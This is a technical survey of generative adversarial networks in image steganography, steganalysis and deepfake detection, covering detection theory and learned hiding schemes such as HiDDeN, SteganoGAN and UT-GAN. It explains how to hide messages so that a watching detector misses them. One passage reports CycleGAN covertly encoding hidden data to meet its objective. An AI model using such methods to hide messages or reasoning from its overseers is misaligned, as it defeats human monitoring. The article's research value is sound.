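# Generative adversarial networks in steganalysis, deepfake detection and misuse

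## How generative adversarial networks work, and what it means to hide or to fake

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images of faces, and the discriminator scores how likely each sample is to be real. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced the method in 2014, and for several years GANs made the most realistic synthetic images available.

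The method came into use in two fields. The first is steganography, which means hiding a message so that an observer does not notice it exists; its counterpart, steganalysis, means deciding whether an image or other file carries such a message. The second field concerns deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings that a neural network has made or altered and that show something that did not happen. Here too, some people make the fakes and others try to detect them. Both kinds of detection have the same mathematical form as the discriminator's task, which is to decide which of two sources a given image came from.

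### The two networks and their objective

Statisticians have long used two-sample tests to check whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents the GAN as a new use for such a test, in which the result becomes the signal that trains a generator.

Training repeats a short cycle. The generator G turns a batch of random numbers, z, into a batch of images, G(z). The discriminator D takes in these images along with a batch of real ones and gives each a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the image is real, assuming half of all the images are. The training program knows which batch each image came from, so it can adjust D's weights slightly to make real images score higher and generated ones lower. It then holds D fixed and works backwards from D's score through each pixel of the generated image to G's weights,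 computing which small change to those weights would have raised the score. It makes that change and starts again with new random numbers. G never receives a real image, so all its information about real images comes through D.

The 2014 procedure updates the networks in turn, with one or more discriminator steps for each generator step. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives the opinion that simultaneous updates, with one step for each network, worked best as of late 2016.

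A single expression covers both halves of the cycle:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images x in the left term and over noise z in the right term. Both logarithms are at most zero. The sum reaches zero only if D scores every real image 1 and every generated image 0, so adjusting D to raise the sum makes D a better classifier. Adjusting G to lower the sum raises D's scores for generated images.

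For any fixed generator one can work out the best discriminator exactly. Take a single image x, and write p_real(x) and p_gen(x) for the probability (strictly, the density) with which each source yields it. If D gives x the score y, then x contributes p_real(x) log y + p_gen(x) log(1 − y) to the sum. The derivative is p_real(x)/y − p_gen(x)/(1 − y), and setting it to zero gives

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)).

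So a perfect discriminator's output, D*, depends only on how much more common the image is in one source than in the other. With D*, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_real and p_gen, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The generator therefore does best when p_gen equals p_real, which makes D* equal to 1/2 everywhere.

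Real training is not guaranteed to reach this theoretical result. The convergence proof assumes that each player can change its function directly, but in practice training changes the weights of a neural network, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* states that the proof does not apply in that case. The objective also weakens the signal that reaches G almost to nothing when D rejects generated images with high confidence, which is when G most needs correcting. The usual remedy is to train G to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))). This keeps the direction of improvement the same but gives G a strong signal while D is rejecting its images.

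### How good a detector can be

Suppose there are only two possible images, A and B. The real source produces each half the time, while the generator produces A 70% of the time and B 30%. If real and generated images are equally common, how often can a detector correctly tell whether a single image is real or generated?

The answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. To calculate it, we add up the absolute differences between p_real and p_gen over all possible images, then halve the sum. In this example, TV is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. TV ranges from 0, for identical sources, to 1, for sources that never produce the same image. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of images, which links it to detection.

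A detector amounts to a set S of images that it labels fake. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the share it gets right is

½ P_gen(S) + ½ (1 − P_real(S)) = ½ + ½ (P_gen(S) − P_real(S)).

The best choice of S holds every image that the generator yields more often than the real source does. The bracket then equals TV, and the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2. Balakrishnan and Tong (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, give the same fact as a least possible error of (1 − TV)/2. (It is old enough that *Mimic and Classify* (2018), a paper on statistical testing, labels it folklore and omits the proof.)

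In the example, the best detector labels A fake and B real. It correctly classifies 70% of generated images and 50% of real ones, or 60% overall, which matches the formula. More computing power or training data cannot raise that figure. The best discriminator scores A at 0.5/1.2, about 0.42, and B at 0.5/0.8, about 0.63.

B has the higher of the two scores, so training shifts the generator's output towards B, which is the right direction. But if the discriminator stayed frozen while the generator trained to the end, the generator would produce only B. The next discriminator would then score B at only 1/3, and the output would swing back. Training the two networks alternately in small steps is meant to prevent this, but it does not always work. A well-known failure of GANs is "mode collapse", in which the generator keeps producing a few kinds of image and neglects the rest.

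The 60% figure assumes that half of the images are fake. If only one in a hundred were fake, an A would still be real more than 98 times in 100, and the most accurate policy would be to label everything real. TV also doesn't determine how the errors divide between missed fakes and false alarms. Suppose a generator copies the real source perfectly four times in five and otherwise produces an image that no camera could take. Its TV is also 0.2 and the best accuracy is again 60%, but a detector can catch a fifth of the fakes without any false alarms. With A and B, any detector that catches some fakes also flags some real images. In every case, the share of fakes caught can exceed the share of real images wrongly flagged by at most TV, as *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) sets out.

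The formula also applies only to a single observation. In the example, someone who sees ten images from the same source, all real or all generated, can be right about 74% of the time, because small differences add up. Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, apply this idea to the pixels within one GAN image. They bound the error by (1 − TV²) to the power n/2, where n is the number of pixels and TV is the distance for a single pixel. With a million pixels and a TV of just 0.01, the bound is below one in 10²¹. No existing detector achieves this. The calculation treats pixels as independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not, and assumes the detector knows both distributions exactly. Still, it explains why a large generated image can be detectable even when each pixel looks right on its own.

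Nobody knows p_real or p_gen for photographs, so nobody can compute TV directly, and a detector's test results can only give a lower bound. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that TV is at least twice a classifier's expected accuracy, minus 1. If a detector is right 80% of the time, TV is therefore at least 0.6. An accuracy of 50% gives no information about TV, since a better detector may exist.

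### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of hidden communication is the "prisoners' problem", which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages, provided that he can read everything. In Simmons's version, he allows this because he hopes to trick one prisoner into accepting a forged message as the other's. The prisoners agree and look for a way to hide their plans in messages that appear innocent.

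Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* describes the result as a covert channel, which passes information through a medium whose observers do not expect it to carry any. The prisoners' messages carried extra bits that proved who had sent them. Each bit of hidden message used up one of these bits, but detecting the channel could be made as hard as breaking the underlying cryptography.

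Later writers named the prisoners Alice and Bob and gave the warden various names. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), she is Eve, a passive warden who reads messages and decides whether they are innocent but does not alter them. (Some real censors did alter messages. In the Second World War, one changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply asked whether father was dead or deceased.) Eve knows the full hiding method but not the secret key that Alice and Bob share. This is the usual assumption in cryptography, where a method is considered weak if it depends on nobody knowing how it works.

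Cachin treats Eve's decision as a statistical test between two distributions, one of innocent messages and one of messages with hidden content. If the distributions are identical, Eve can do no better than guess, and the system is perfectly secure. Cachin warns that a message encrypted with a one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, meets this definition when hidden among random bits, because it looks exactly like them, but no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. How well a method hides messages therefore depends on how closely its output matches the traffic Eve expects.

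In image steganography, the cover image is the original, and the stego image is the version that carries the hidden message. A simple way to hide a message is to change some pixels by a single brightness level, which is far too little for the eye to notice. The payload is the message, or its size in bits per pixel (bpp), which is the number of message bits divided by the number of pixels. *Joint Lossless Compression and Steganography for Medical Images via Large Language Models* (2025) uses payloads from 0.025 to 0.2 bpp. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, that is about 800 bytes (a paragraph of text) to about 6,500 bytes (roughly a thousand words).

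Eve can make two mistakes. A false alarm is a cover image that she takes for a stego image, and a missed detection is a stego image that she takes for a cover image. *Natias* (2024), a paper on hiding messages from neural detectors, averages the rates of these two mistakes to get a total error. This average is the detection error rate, usually written P_E. It is the share of images that a detector misjudges when cover and stego images are equally common, so a detector with a P_E of 50% is no better than guessing. Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as stego, and P_E is the average at the threshold that makes it lowest. *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (Levecque, Noirault and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on messages hidden in AI-generated images.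 P_E was 48.4% when Eve judged single images, and 34.0% when she judged batches of 100 images that were either all innocent or all carrying messages.

Because P_E is an average, two detectors with the same P_E can make very different mistakes. Cachin points out that outside rules may forbid Eve from ever accusing an innocent prisoner.

The same best-detector formula applies to steganalysis, with cover and stego images in place of real and generated ones. *Cover-Parameterised Multichannel Hybrid Steganography* (2025) gives the lowest possible P_E as (1 − TV)/2 and uses this to interpret its own tests. At 0.40 bpp, the detector Yedroudj-Net classified 82.69% of images correctly, which puts TV at roughly 0.65 or more. At 0.10 bpp, all the detectors were close to chance, which the paper interprets as a sign that the hidden message left only a weak trace. This follows only if the detectors were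 near the best possible, though it may well be true. Even at 0.40 bpp, where the payload was plainly detectable, Ye-Net, another detector tested, did worse than Yedroudj-Net.

### Forgers, detectors and teachers

The word "deepfake" joins "deep learning" and "fake", and Agarwal and Varshney write that it comes "with an implied use for unethical purposes", such as dating scams, blackmail and fake grassroots support. The definition at the start of this section leaves out intent because a detector has only the file, which may be the same whether its maker was dubbing a film or forging a confession. A method that serves both protective and harmful ends is called dual-use. Steganography is also dual-use, since the warden looking for hidden messages may be a prison officer or a government censor.

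Diffusion models have largely displaced GANs in image generation. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Some diffusion models now also use adversarial training.

The GAN still matters for both fields because its discriminator is built like a detector, but its training limits its use as one. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (Chaumont, 2019) describes steganalysis networks that work much like a discriminator, taking in an image and producing two numbers that sum to one, loosely the "probabilities" of cover and stego. If GAN training went perfectly, the discriminator would end up giving 1/2 for every image and would be useless for catching fakes. In practice, the only fakes it has trained on come from one generator, and developers usually discard it.

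The qualities that make a good detector can get in the way of training. Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, rebuilt the GAN objective around the lowest achievable classification error. When real and generated images are equally common, the generator minimises TV itself, so G trains directly against the best possible detector. But that detector's score can jump from 0 to 1 between nearly identical images, which gives the generator no slope to follow, and training was unstable. They therefore limited how fast the score could change between images, which made the detector less accurate but its signal more useful for training. In this form the method beat WGAN-GP, an established GAN variant with a similar limit. After 20 passes through the small photographs of CIFAR-10, its Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics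 of generated and real images and is better when lower, was 44.2, against 60.0 for WGAN-GP.

Goodfellow's tutorial suggests that the discriminator is "more like a teacher" than an adversary, because it passes everything it has measured to the generator. The discriminator does a detector's job, but it is trained to improve the generator. A detector built to catch forgeries or hidden messages can also help improve a generator, because anyone who can obtain its scores can use them to train the next one.

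## Networks that learn to hide messages in images, 2016 to 2019

Steganographers were using detectors to improve their hiding methods three years before the first GAN. The standard methods of the early 2010s, such as HUGO, WOW and S-UNIWARD, give each pixel an embedding cost, a measure of how much changing that pixel raises the risk of detection. Experts write a rule that sets low costs in textured areas and high costs in smooth ones, and a code then fits the message into the image at a low total cost. The rule does not change when steganalysts respond to it.

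MOD (2011), by Tomas Filler and Jessica Fridrich, and ASO (2012), by Sarra Kouider, Marc Chaumont and William Puech, instead simulated the contest on the sender's computer. As Chaumont describes them, both methods repeat two steps. The embedding algorithm changes the costs to move stego images towards the covers' side of the classifier's boundary, and then the classifier retrains on the new stego images. MOD used a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and changed the costs to shrink that margin. ASO used an ensemble of simpler classifiers. Bob needed no training for either method because he could read the message with the same code as before. Chaumont warns that a weak classifier in such a loop can be counterproductive for the sender.

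The idea then went unused for about five years. GANs revived it because backpropagation, the procedure that traces an error back to each weight, could now train all the networks together.

### Alice, Bob and Eve as networks

Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, trained three networks, Alice, Bob and Eve, on a toy encryption task without giving them an encryption algorithm. Alice produces a ciphertext from a message of 16, 32 or 64 bits and a random key of the same length. Bob receives the ciphertext and the key, Eve receives only the ciphertext, and both are trained to reconstruct the message.

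Eve trains to make as few errors as possible. Alice and Bob train to reduce Bob's errors plus a penalty,

(N/2 − Eve's errors)² / (N/2)²,

where N is the number of bits in the message. The penalty is zero when Eve gets exactly half the bits wrong, which is what guessing would give. Rewarding Alice for making Eve wrong about everything would fail, because Eve could then flip every bit and be right about everything. Training alternated one batch of examples for Alice and Bob with two for Eve, to give Eve a slight advantage.

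The networks learned forms of encryption, although the final versions usually let Eve recover slightly more bits than she would by guessing. Testing against a few trained opponents is also much weaker than the tests cryptographers apply, since a good cipher has to resist every feasible attack. The task did not require the networks to hide the existence of a message, so the ciphertext could be obviously encrypted as long as Eve could not read it.

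### Generating safer covers

One way to bring GANs into steganography was to keep an existing embedding method and generate cover images to suit it. Volkhonskiy, Nazarov and colleagues (2017), in *Steganographic Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed SGAN, which adds a second discriminator, S, to the usual generator G and discriminator D. S is a steganalyser, and S(x) is its estimate of the probability that image x carries one. Stego(x) is the image after embedding. The objective is

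min over G, max over D and S of
α (E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]) + (1 − α) E[log S(Stego(G(z))) + log(1 − S(G(z)))].

The part multiplied by α is the ordinary GAN objective. The rest has the same form, but S compares generated images that carry a message with ones that don't. G therefore has to make images that look real and show little trace of embedding. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between these aims. At 1, SGAN is an ordinary GAN. At 0.7 or below, its images looked like noise, which hides small changes well but would make any warden suspicious.

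The tests used 64-by-64-pixel celebrity faces. The embedding method hid 0.4 bits per pixel by adding 1 to or subtracting 1 from pixel values in one colour channel, so that their last bits encoded the message. A separate steganalyser, trained on real photographs, was right 96.2% of the time on real photographs, 50.1% on SGAN's images and 52.2% on images from an ordinary GAN. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy therefore came from testing the steganalyser on a kind of image it had not been trained on, a problem called cover-source mismatch.

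When Volkhonskiy and colleagues trained the steganalyser on images from the ordinary GAN, its accuracy rose to 98.2% on test images made with the same random seed, the number that determines the generator's noise input. With a new seed, accuracy fell to 51.7%, and training on several seeds raised it only to 64.9%. A new seed should only produce different images from the same generator, so the steganalyser may have partly memorised its training images.

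Shi, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *SSGAN*, kept the objective but used WGAN, a GAN variant that trains more steadily, and a stronger steganalyser called GNCNN. They report detection accuracy of 72% on their own images and 90% on SGAN's. The 90% is hard to reconcile with the 50.1% in the SGAN paper and suggests that the earlier result depended more on the detector than on the images.

Chaumont doubts that generating covers is worth the trouble. Alice could choose real, unpublished photographs that suit her purpose because they have plenty of noise or texture. She would also avoid the risk that a detector of synthetic images flags hers.

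### Training the hider and the reader together

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Generating steganographic images via adversarial training*, replaced the hand-designed embedding method with a network called Alice, which takes a cover image and a message and outputs a stego image. A second network, Bob, tries to recover the message from it, and a third, Eve, scores images as cover or stego. Alice trains on a weighted sum of the distance between the cover and stego images, Bob's error, and a term that rewards lowering Eve's accuracy. Hayes and Danezis chose the weights by trial and error.

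The images measured 32 by 32 pixels and carried 100 to 400 bits, or about 0.1 to 0.4 bits per pixel (bpp). Bob recovered the whole message from celebrity faces at both 0.1 and 0.4 bpp. On BOSS, a standard steganalysis set of 10,000 greyscale photographs, it recovered 99.8% of the bits at 0.1 bpp. By the end of training on the faces, Eve did no better than chance.

Eve's failure to detect Alice's stego images during training was little evidence that they were hard to detect. Hayes and Danezis fixed Alice's weights, used the network to make a new set of stego images, and trained an Eve network on them with the correct labels. They did the same with ATS, an existing steganalyser, and repeated both tests for three older hiding methods. The table gives the share of images that each detector classified correctly at 0.4 bpp. A lower share means that the hidden messages were harder to detect.

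| Hiding method | BOSS, ATS | BOSS, Eve | Faces, ATS | Faces, Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (learned) | 83% | 79% | 95% | 90% |
| HUGO | 66% | 59% | 94% | 89% |
| WOW | 75% | 74% | 89% | 85% |
| S-UNIWARD | 77% | 72% | 91% | 84% |

On the face images, Eve's accuracy rose from chance during adversarial training to 90% afterwards. Training had stopped when one particular Eve was failing, but the images still differed enough from covers for a freshly trained Eve to tell them apart. As a steganalyser, Eve came within 1 to 7 percentage points of ATS in every test. It also trained about ten times faster and didn't need experts to choose which image statistics to measure.

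Alice's images were the easiest to detect in every comparison. Hayes and Danezis call the scheme competitive, which is fair for the faces, where every method did badly. On BOSS, however, ATS misclassified 17% of images with Alice and 34% with HUGO. *Synchronized Detection and Recovery of Steganographic Messages with Adversarial Learning* (Shi and Zhang, 2018) concludes that the images from its own three-network scheme "are harder to detect", but its results show that they were also easier to detect than those from HUGO and S-UNIWARD. GNCNN classified 83% correctly for the new scheme, against 72% for HUGO and 75% for S-UNIWARD.

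### HiDDeN and SteganoGAN

Websites routinely compress and resize pictures, so a hidden message is of limited use if it survives only in a perfect copy of the image. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues at Stanford addressed this in *HiDDeN* (2018) with a system that damages the image during training. The encoder turns the cover image into a stack of features. It then attaches a copy of the entire message at every pixel position, so that any part of the image can carry any bit, and produces the stego image. A noise layer with no trainable weights blurs, crops or compresses the stego image before the decoder reads it. An adversary network learns to distinguish stego images from covers. Without the adversary, the watermarking version produced visible blemishes.

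Zhu and colleagues could not train the network directly through JPEG compression, because JPEG rounds the strengths of the patterns that make up each block of the image, and rounding provides no useful gradient for training. They instead imitated JPEG by deleting the fine patterns that it stores most coarsely. A network trained without any noise recovered 50% of the bits after real JPEG compression, the same as guessing, while one trained on the imitation recovered 85%. Later systems reused the design for watermarks, where this robustness is useful.

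HiDDeN hid 52 bits in each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.2 bits per pixel, and decoded fewer than one bit in 100,000 incorrectly. ATS classified images correctly 98% of the time when it had the trained network, but only 50% of the time when it had just five other networks trained in the same way from different random starting points. Its accuracy on the older hiding methods was 68% to 70%. The trained weights therefore act as a secret key, and the scheme offers almost no protection if they leak.

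*SteganoGAN* (Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) was designed for larger payloads. It gives each pixel its own share of the message, up to six bits, whereas HiDDeN copies the whole message to every pixel. At 1 bit per pixel (bpp), HiDDeN's approach would attach 172,800 values to every pixel of a 360 by 480 image. Each later stage of SteganoGAN's encoder also receives the message again, along with the output of all earlier stages. These connections raised the best payload on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, from 3.4 to 4.4 bpp.

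The figure of 4.4 bits per pixel is calculated from the decoder's accuracy. At six bits per pixel, the decoder got 87% of the bits right, so a usable message needs some bits for error correction. A Reed–Solomon code that turns k units of data into n units can correct up to (n − k)/2 errors. If a share p of the units arrives wrong, pn must be no more than (n − k)/2, so the share left for data, k/n, is at most 1 − 2p. With p at 0.13, that share is at most 0.74, and six times 0.74 is about 4.4.

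The 4.4 bits per pixel (bpp) figure is optimistic because Reed–Solomon codes count errors in groups of bits, and one wrong bit makes the whole group wrong. If the errors fall independently and evenly, Shannon's limit, which no code can beat, leaves about 44% of the bits for data, or roughly 2.7 bpp. Reaching 4.4 bpp would require the errors to cluster in places that the receiver can identify. The images were also in colour, so 4.4 bpp is about 1.5 bits per colour value, while much of the earlier work used greyscale. On Div2K, a set with more open scenery and less clutter, the calculated payload never exceeded 2.6 bpp.

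How well SteganoGAN's images escaped detection depended heavily on the detector. StegExpose, a public tool for finding an older kind of embedding, scored 0.59 on them at the full payload. This score is the chance that the tool ranks a random stego image as more suspicious than a random cover, so 0.5 is guessing. When Zhang and colleagues trained the neural detector Ye-Net on SteganoGAN images, they had to cut the payload to about 2 bpp to keep its score at or below 0.8. By their rough comparison, at a 20% detection error, WOW can hide 0.3 bpp, S-UNIWARD 0.4 bpp and SteganoGAN 2 bpp. But the WOW and S-UNIWARD figures come from different images, and this Ye-Net was not trained on output from the exact network under test.

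### Hiding that nobody asked for

All these schemes set out to hide something. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a network doing it with no message and no instruction to hide one. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image without needing matched pairs. It trains one network, F, to turn aerial photographs into maps and another, G, to turn maps into photographs. Two discriminators check that the results look real. A further term in the objective,

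‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

penalises any difference between a photograph x, or a map y, and what comes back after a round trip.

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. In one test photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map that CycleGAN made from it showed the roof as plain grey, yet when CycleGAN turned that map back into a photograph, the dots were in the right places. Strong contrast enhancement revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern in parts of the map that looked empty.

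The training objective led F to hide information in the map. A map leaves out details such as roof colours and trees, so many photographs fit the same map, and an ordinary map does not hold enough information to rebuild the original photograph. The round-trip term still requires an accurate reconstruction, while the discriminator checks only that the map looks like a map. F met both requirements by encoding the missing details in a signal too faint to spoil the map, and G learned to decode it.

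Several experiments support this reading. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues also edited a tree into a photograph in two places, separately, and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees. They could also make G produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint signal to almost any map.

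They advised care with objectives that chain networks together, because one network can exploit another's sensitivity to tiny changes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case in its discussion of training goals met in unintended ways.

### Missing keys, unrounded pixels and weak tests

CycleGAN's hidden signal could not survive JPEG compression. The schemes designed to hide messages had a more basic problem, which was that their encoders produced fractional pixel values while ordinary image files store whole numbers. Their decoders had trained on the fractional values, and Yedroudj, Comby and Chaumont (2019), in *Steganography using a 3-player game*, report that the decoder, Bob, could no longer extract the message correctly after rounding. That paper and Chaumont's survey describe this as one of several faults in Hayes and Danezis's scheme and HiDDeN.

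Neither scheme takes a secret key as an input. In Hayes and Danezis's scheme, the sender transmits the trained model, about 70 MB, in advance, and the model serves as the shared secret. Chaumont argues that this amounts to using the same key for every image, which makes stego images easy to detect. The networks were also limited to images or patches of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and covering a large picture with such patches can leave traces where the patches meet.

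He also objects to the choice of detector. Both papers relied on ATS, which was designed for cases where the steganalyst lacks training images from the right source. ATS assumes that embedding always shifts an image's statistics in the same direction, which a learned method need not do. Chaumont says both schemes are very easy to detect with a strong detector when Eve knows everything but the key, as is usually assumed. HiDDeN's own 98% result supports his claim.

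Yedroudj and colleagues rebuilt the three-network game to meet these objections. They used a secret key to scatter the message bits across the image, so a new key gives a new stego image. The networks handle images of 256 by 256 pixels, and Eve is Yedroudj-Net, a strong steganalyser already trained on S-UNIWARD images. They added rounding only near the end of training, because the networks failed to converge when it was there from the start.

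Their first version let Alice change pixels by any amount. Bob read every bit, but the detector's error rate, P_E, was below 4%. The second version allowed changes of only −1, 0 or +1, which raised P_E to 10.2%, but Bob misread 12% of the bits. In the third, Bob first estimated the original cover and subtracted it from the stego image to isolate the changes, which halved his errors to 6%. P_E was 10.8%, and the payload was about 0.3 bpp after allowing for error correction.

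Under the same conditions, P_E was 22.4% for WOW and 27.3% for S-UNIWARD. A higher P_E means detection is less reliable, so the repaired scheme was still about twice as easy to detect as WOW, which dates from 2012. The true gap is probably wider, because a reliable message would have to be smaller than 0.3 bpp. The error-correcting code repairs only one wrong bit in each block of 15, and if 6% of bits are wrong at random, more than a fifth of blocks contain at least two. Hiding less did not make the learned scheme harder to detect, since its P_E was still 11.1% at 0.1 bpp.

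More encouragingly, CovPool-Net, a newer detector that was not used in training, did no better than Yedroudj-Net, with a P_E of 11.3%. Alice had therefore learned more than how to evade one particular detector. Alice had also learned to concentrate changes in textured areas, as the expert-written rules do, without being programmed to. WOW and S-UNIWARD rely on a mathematical code to embed the message, which Bob can decode exactly, while these networks had to learn their own code during training. Yedroudj and colleagues considered building a ready-made code into Alice and Bob, but left it for later work.

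## Networks that learn where to hide a message, 2017 to 2025

Another group of methods pairs a ready-made code with a network that only estimates how risky it would be to change each pixel. These methods have outperformed the best hand-written rules of the early 2010s.

### Placing a message at the lowest cost

The framework they share is minimum-distortion embedding. Let x_i be the value of pixel i in the cover image and y_i its value in the stego image, where the two differ by at most 1. If ρ_i is the pixel's embedding cost, the total distortion is

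D = Σ ρ_i |y_i − x_i|.

Alice has a message of a given length and wants the stego image that carries it with the lowest D. Adding up the costs assumes that changing one pixel does not affect the risk of changing its neighbour. The assumption isn't quite true, but it keeps the search manageable.

The code gives Alice several ways to write the same message. Suppose three pixels have last bits b₁, b₂ and b₃. Bob reads one message bit from whether b₁ + b₃ is odd and another from whether b₂ + b₃ is odd. If both message bits are wrong, Alice can correct them by changing the third pixel alone or by changing the first two. Say the third pixel lies in a clear sky and changing it has a distortion score of 10, while the other two lie in grass and have scores of 2 each. Alice changes the two grass pixels, because their total is 4. Bob does the same two sums either way and doesn't need to know the scores.

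Syndrome-trellis codes, which Filler, Judas and Fridrich published in 2011, apply this idea to whole images. Each message bit depends on a group of pixels, the groups overlap, and an efficient search finds the changes that give every group the correct bit with the least total distortion. That distortion comes close to the theoretical minimum. A layered version uses both +1 and −1 changes. Bob needs the secret key, the message length and a short calculation, but no neural network, and he recovers the message exactly if nobody has altered the image.

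Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014) wrote in *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain* that, with good codes available, designing the distortion was "essentially the only task left to the steganographer". Their design, S-UNIWARD, filters the image in three directions to get numbers that are large where the brightness varies unpredictably. It then adds up the relative changes that embedding makes to these numbers. A change in a smooth area adds a lot of distortion because it alters numbers close to zero. So does a change on a clean edge, where the brightness jumps across the edge but is easy to predict along it.

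HILL, also from 2014, is simpler. As Wu and Wang (2025) describe in *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, it uses a small filter to measure how much each pixel differs from its surroundings, then averages the size of the difference over 3 by 3 pixels. It takes the reciprocal, so that busy areas get low costs, and averages again over 15 by 15 pixels, so that neighbouring pixels get similar costs.

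### From probabilities to costs

A network can learn costs indirectly, by learning how often each pixel should change. Let p be the probability that a pixel goes up by 1, and let it go down by 1 equally often, so that it stays the same with probability 1 − 2p. The pixel can then carry at most

h(p) = −2p log₂ p − (1 − 2p) log₂(1 − 2p)

bits, which is the entropy of the three outcomes. At p = 0.1 this is about 0.92 bits, and at p = 0.01 about 0.16 bits.

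The second pixel carries less data, but it changes only 2% of the time, compared with 20% for the first. It therefore carries about 8 bits per change, while the first carries 4.6. Alice should therefore use the riskier pixels occasionally instead of filling the safe ones to their limit of 1.58 bits.

At the cheapest arrangement, a small increase in p must buy the same number of extra bits per unit of extra cost at every pixel. Otherwise Alice could save by moving some of the message from one pixel to another. Differentiating h(p) shows that the extra bits are proportional to ln(1/p − 2), while the extra expected cost is proportional to ρ. The two must therefore keep a fixed ratio across the image, and since only the relative sizes of the costs matter, the ratio can be 1:

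ρ = ln(1/p − 2).

The cost is 2.08 at p = 0.1 and 4.58 at p = 0.01. It is zero at p = 1/3, where all three outcomes are equally likely.

### Training the cost map against a detector

Tang, Tan, Li and Huang built the first GAN of this kind, ASDL-GAN, in 2017. Its generator takes a cover image and outputs a change probability for every pixel. During training, a simulator replaces the syndrome-trellis code. It draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each pixel, adds 1 to the pixel if r is below p, subtracts 1 if r is above 1 − p, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The discriminator is a steganalyser trained to distinguish the result from the cover. After training, Alice keeps the generator, converts its probabilities into costs and hides her real message with the syndrome-trellis code.

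The random draw blocks training. If r is 0.05, the pixel goes up by 1 whether p is 0.10 or 0.11, so a small change in p has no effect on the image and the gradient is zero. ASDL-GAN worked around this with a small network that had learned beforehand to imitate the draw. Its successor UT-GAN, from *Spatial Image Steganography Based on Generative Adversarial Network* (2018), uses a fixed formula instead:

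m = ½ tanh(γ(p − r)) − ½ tanh(γ(p − (1 − r))).

Here m is the simulated change, and tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The constant γ, set to 60, controls how steeply it rises. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.05, m is 0.998, almost a full change. With r = 0.09 it is only 0.77, and raising p to 0.11 lifts it to 0.92. The discriminator's feedback can therefore reach the generator through the pixels whose random number fell near the threshold, and a large image has thousands of those. Fractional pixel values occur only during training, so they don't ruin messages as they did in some earlier schemes.

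UT-GAN's generator minimises

−α·l_D + β(C − HWQ)².

The discriminator's loss, l_D, is high when the discriminator misclassifies images, so the first term rewards the generator for fooling it. C is the capacity of the image, the sum of h(p) over all pixels. H and W are the image's height and width, and Q is the intended payload in bpp. Without the second term, the generator could fool the discriminator by setting every p to zero, which would leave the cover unchanged and nothing to detect.

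The usual weights are α = 1 and β = 10⁻⁷. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels at 0.4 bpp, the target is about 26,200 bits. Missing it by 1% adds 0.007 to the loss and missing it by 10% adds 0.69. This penalty keeps the payload close to the target but does not restrict where the generator places the bits.

The generator is a U-Net, which shrinks the image in steps to take in its wider context and then enlarges it again, with direct connections that preserve fine detail. The journal version, *An Embedding Cost Learning Framework Using GAN*, also describes giving the discriminator several high-pass filters, which remove most of the picture and leave the fine noise that contains the changes.

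### Overtaking the hand-written rules

SPAR-RL (2021) replaced the smooth formula with reinforcement learning. One network samples an action for each pixel (−1, 0 or +1), and a second network, acting as the detector, assigns rewards to those actions. Training makes the rewarded actions more likely, so no gradient has to pass through the sampling step.

Steg-GMAN (2023) went back to the GAN but used several steganalysers as discriminators. In each round, only the weakest steganalyser updates its weights, while the generator learns from the strongest (Luo, 2025, *Steganography with Generative Multi-Adversarial Network*). Luo and colleagues trained the networks on one collection of photographs and tested them on others. The table gives the detection error rates, in per cent, on the BOSS photographs at 0.4 bpp. Higher error rates are better for Alice.

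| Detector | HILL | ASDL-GAN | UT-GAN | SPAR-RL | Steg-GMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 26.9 | 24.5 | 28.6 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| Xu-Net | 28.0 | 28.8 | 33.6 | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| Yedroudj-Net | 19.5 | 23.1 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 30.9 |
| SRNet | 17.3 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 26.2 |
| CovNet | 16.1 | 13.7 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 25.4 |

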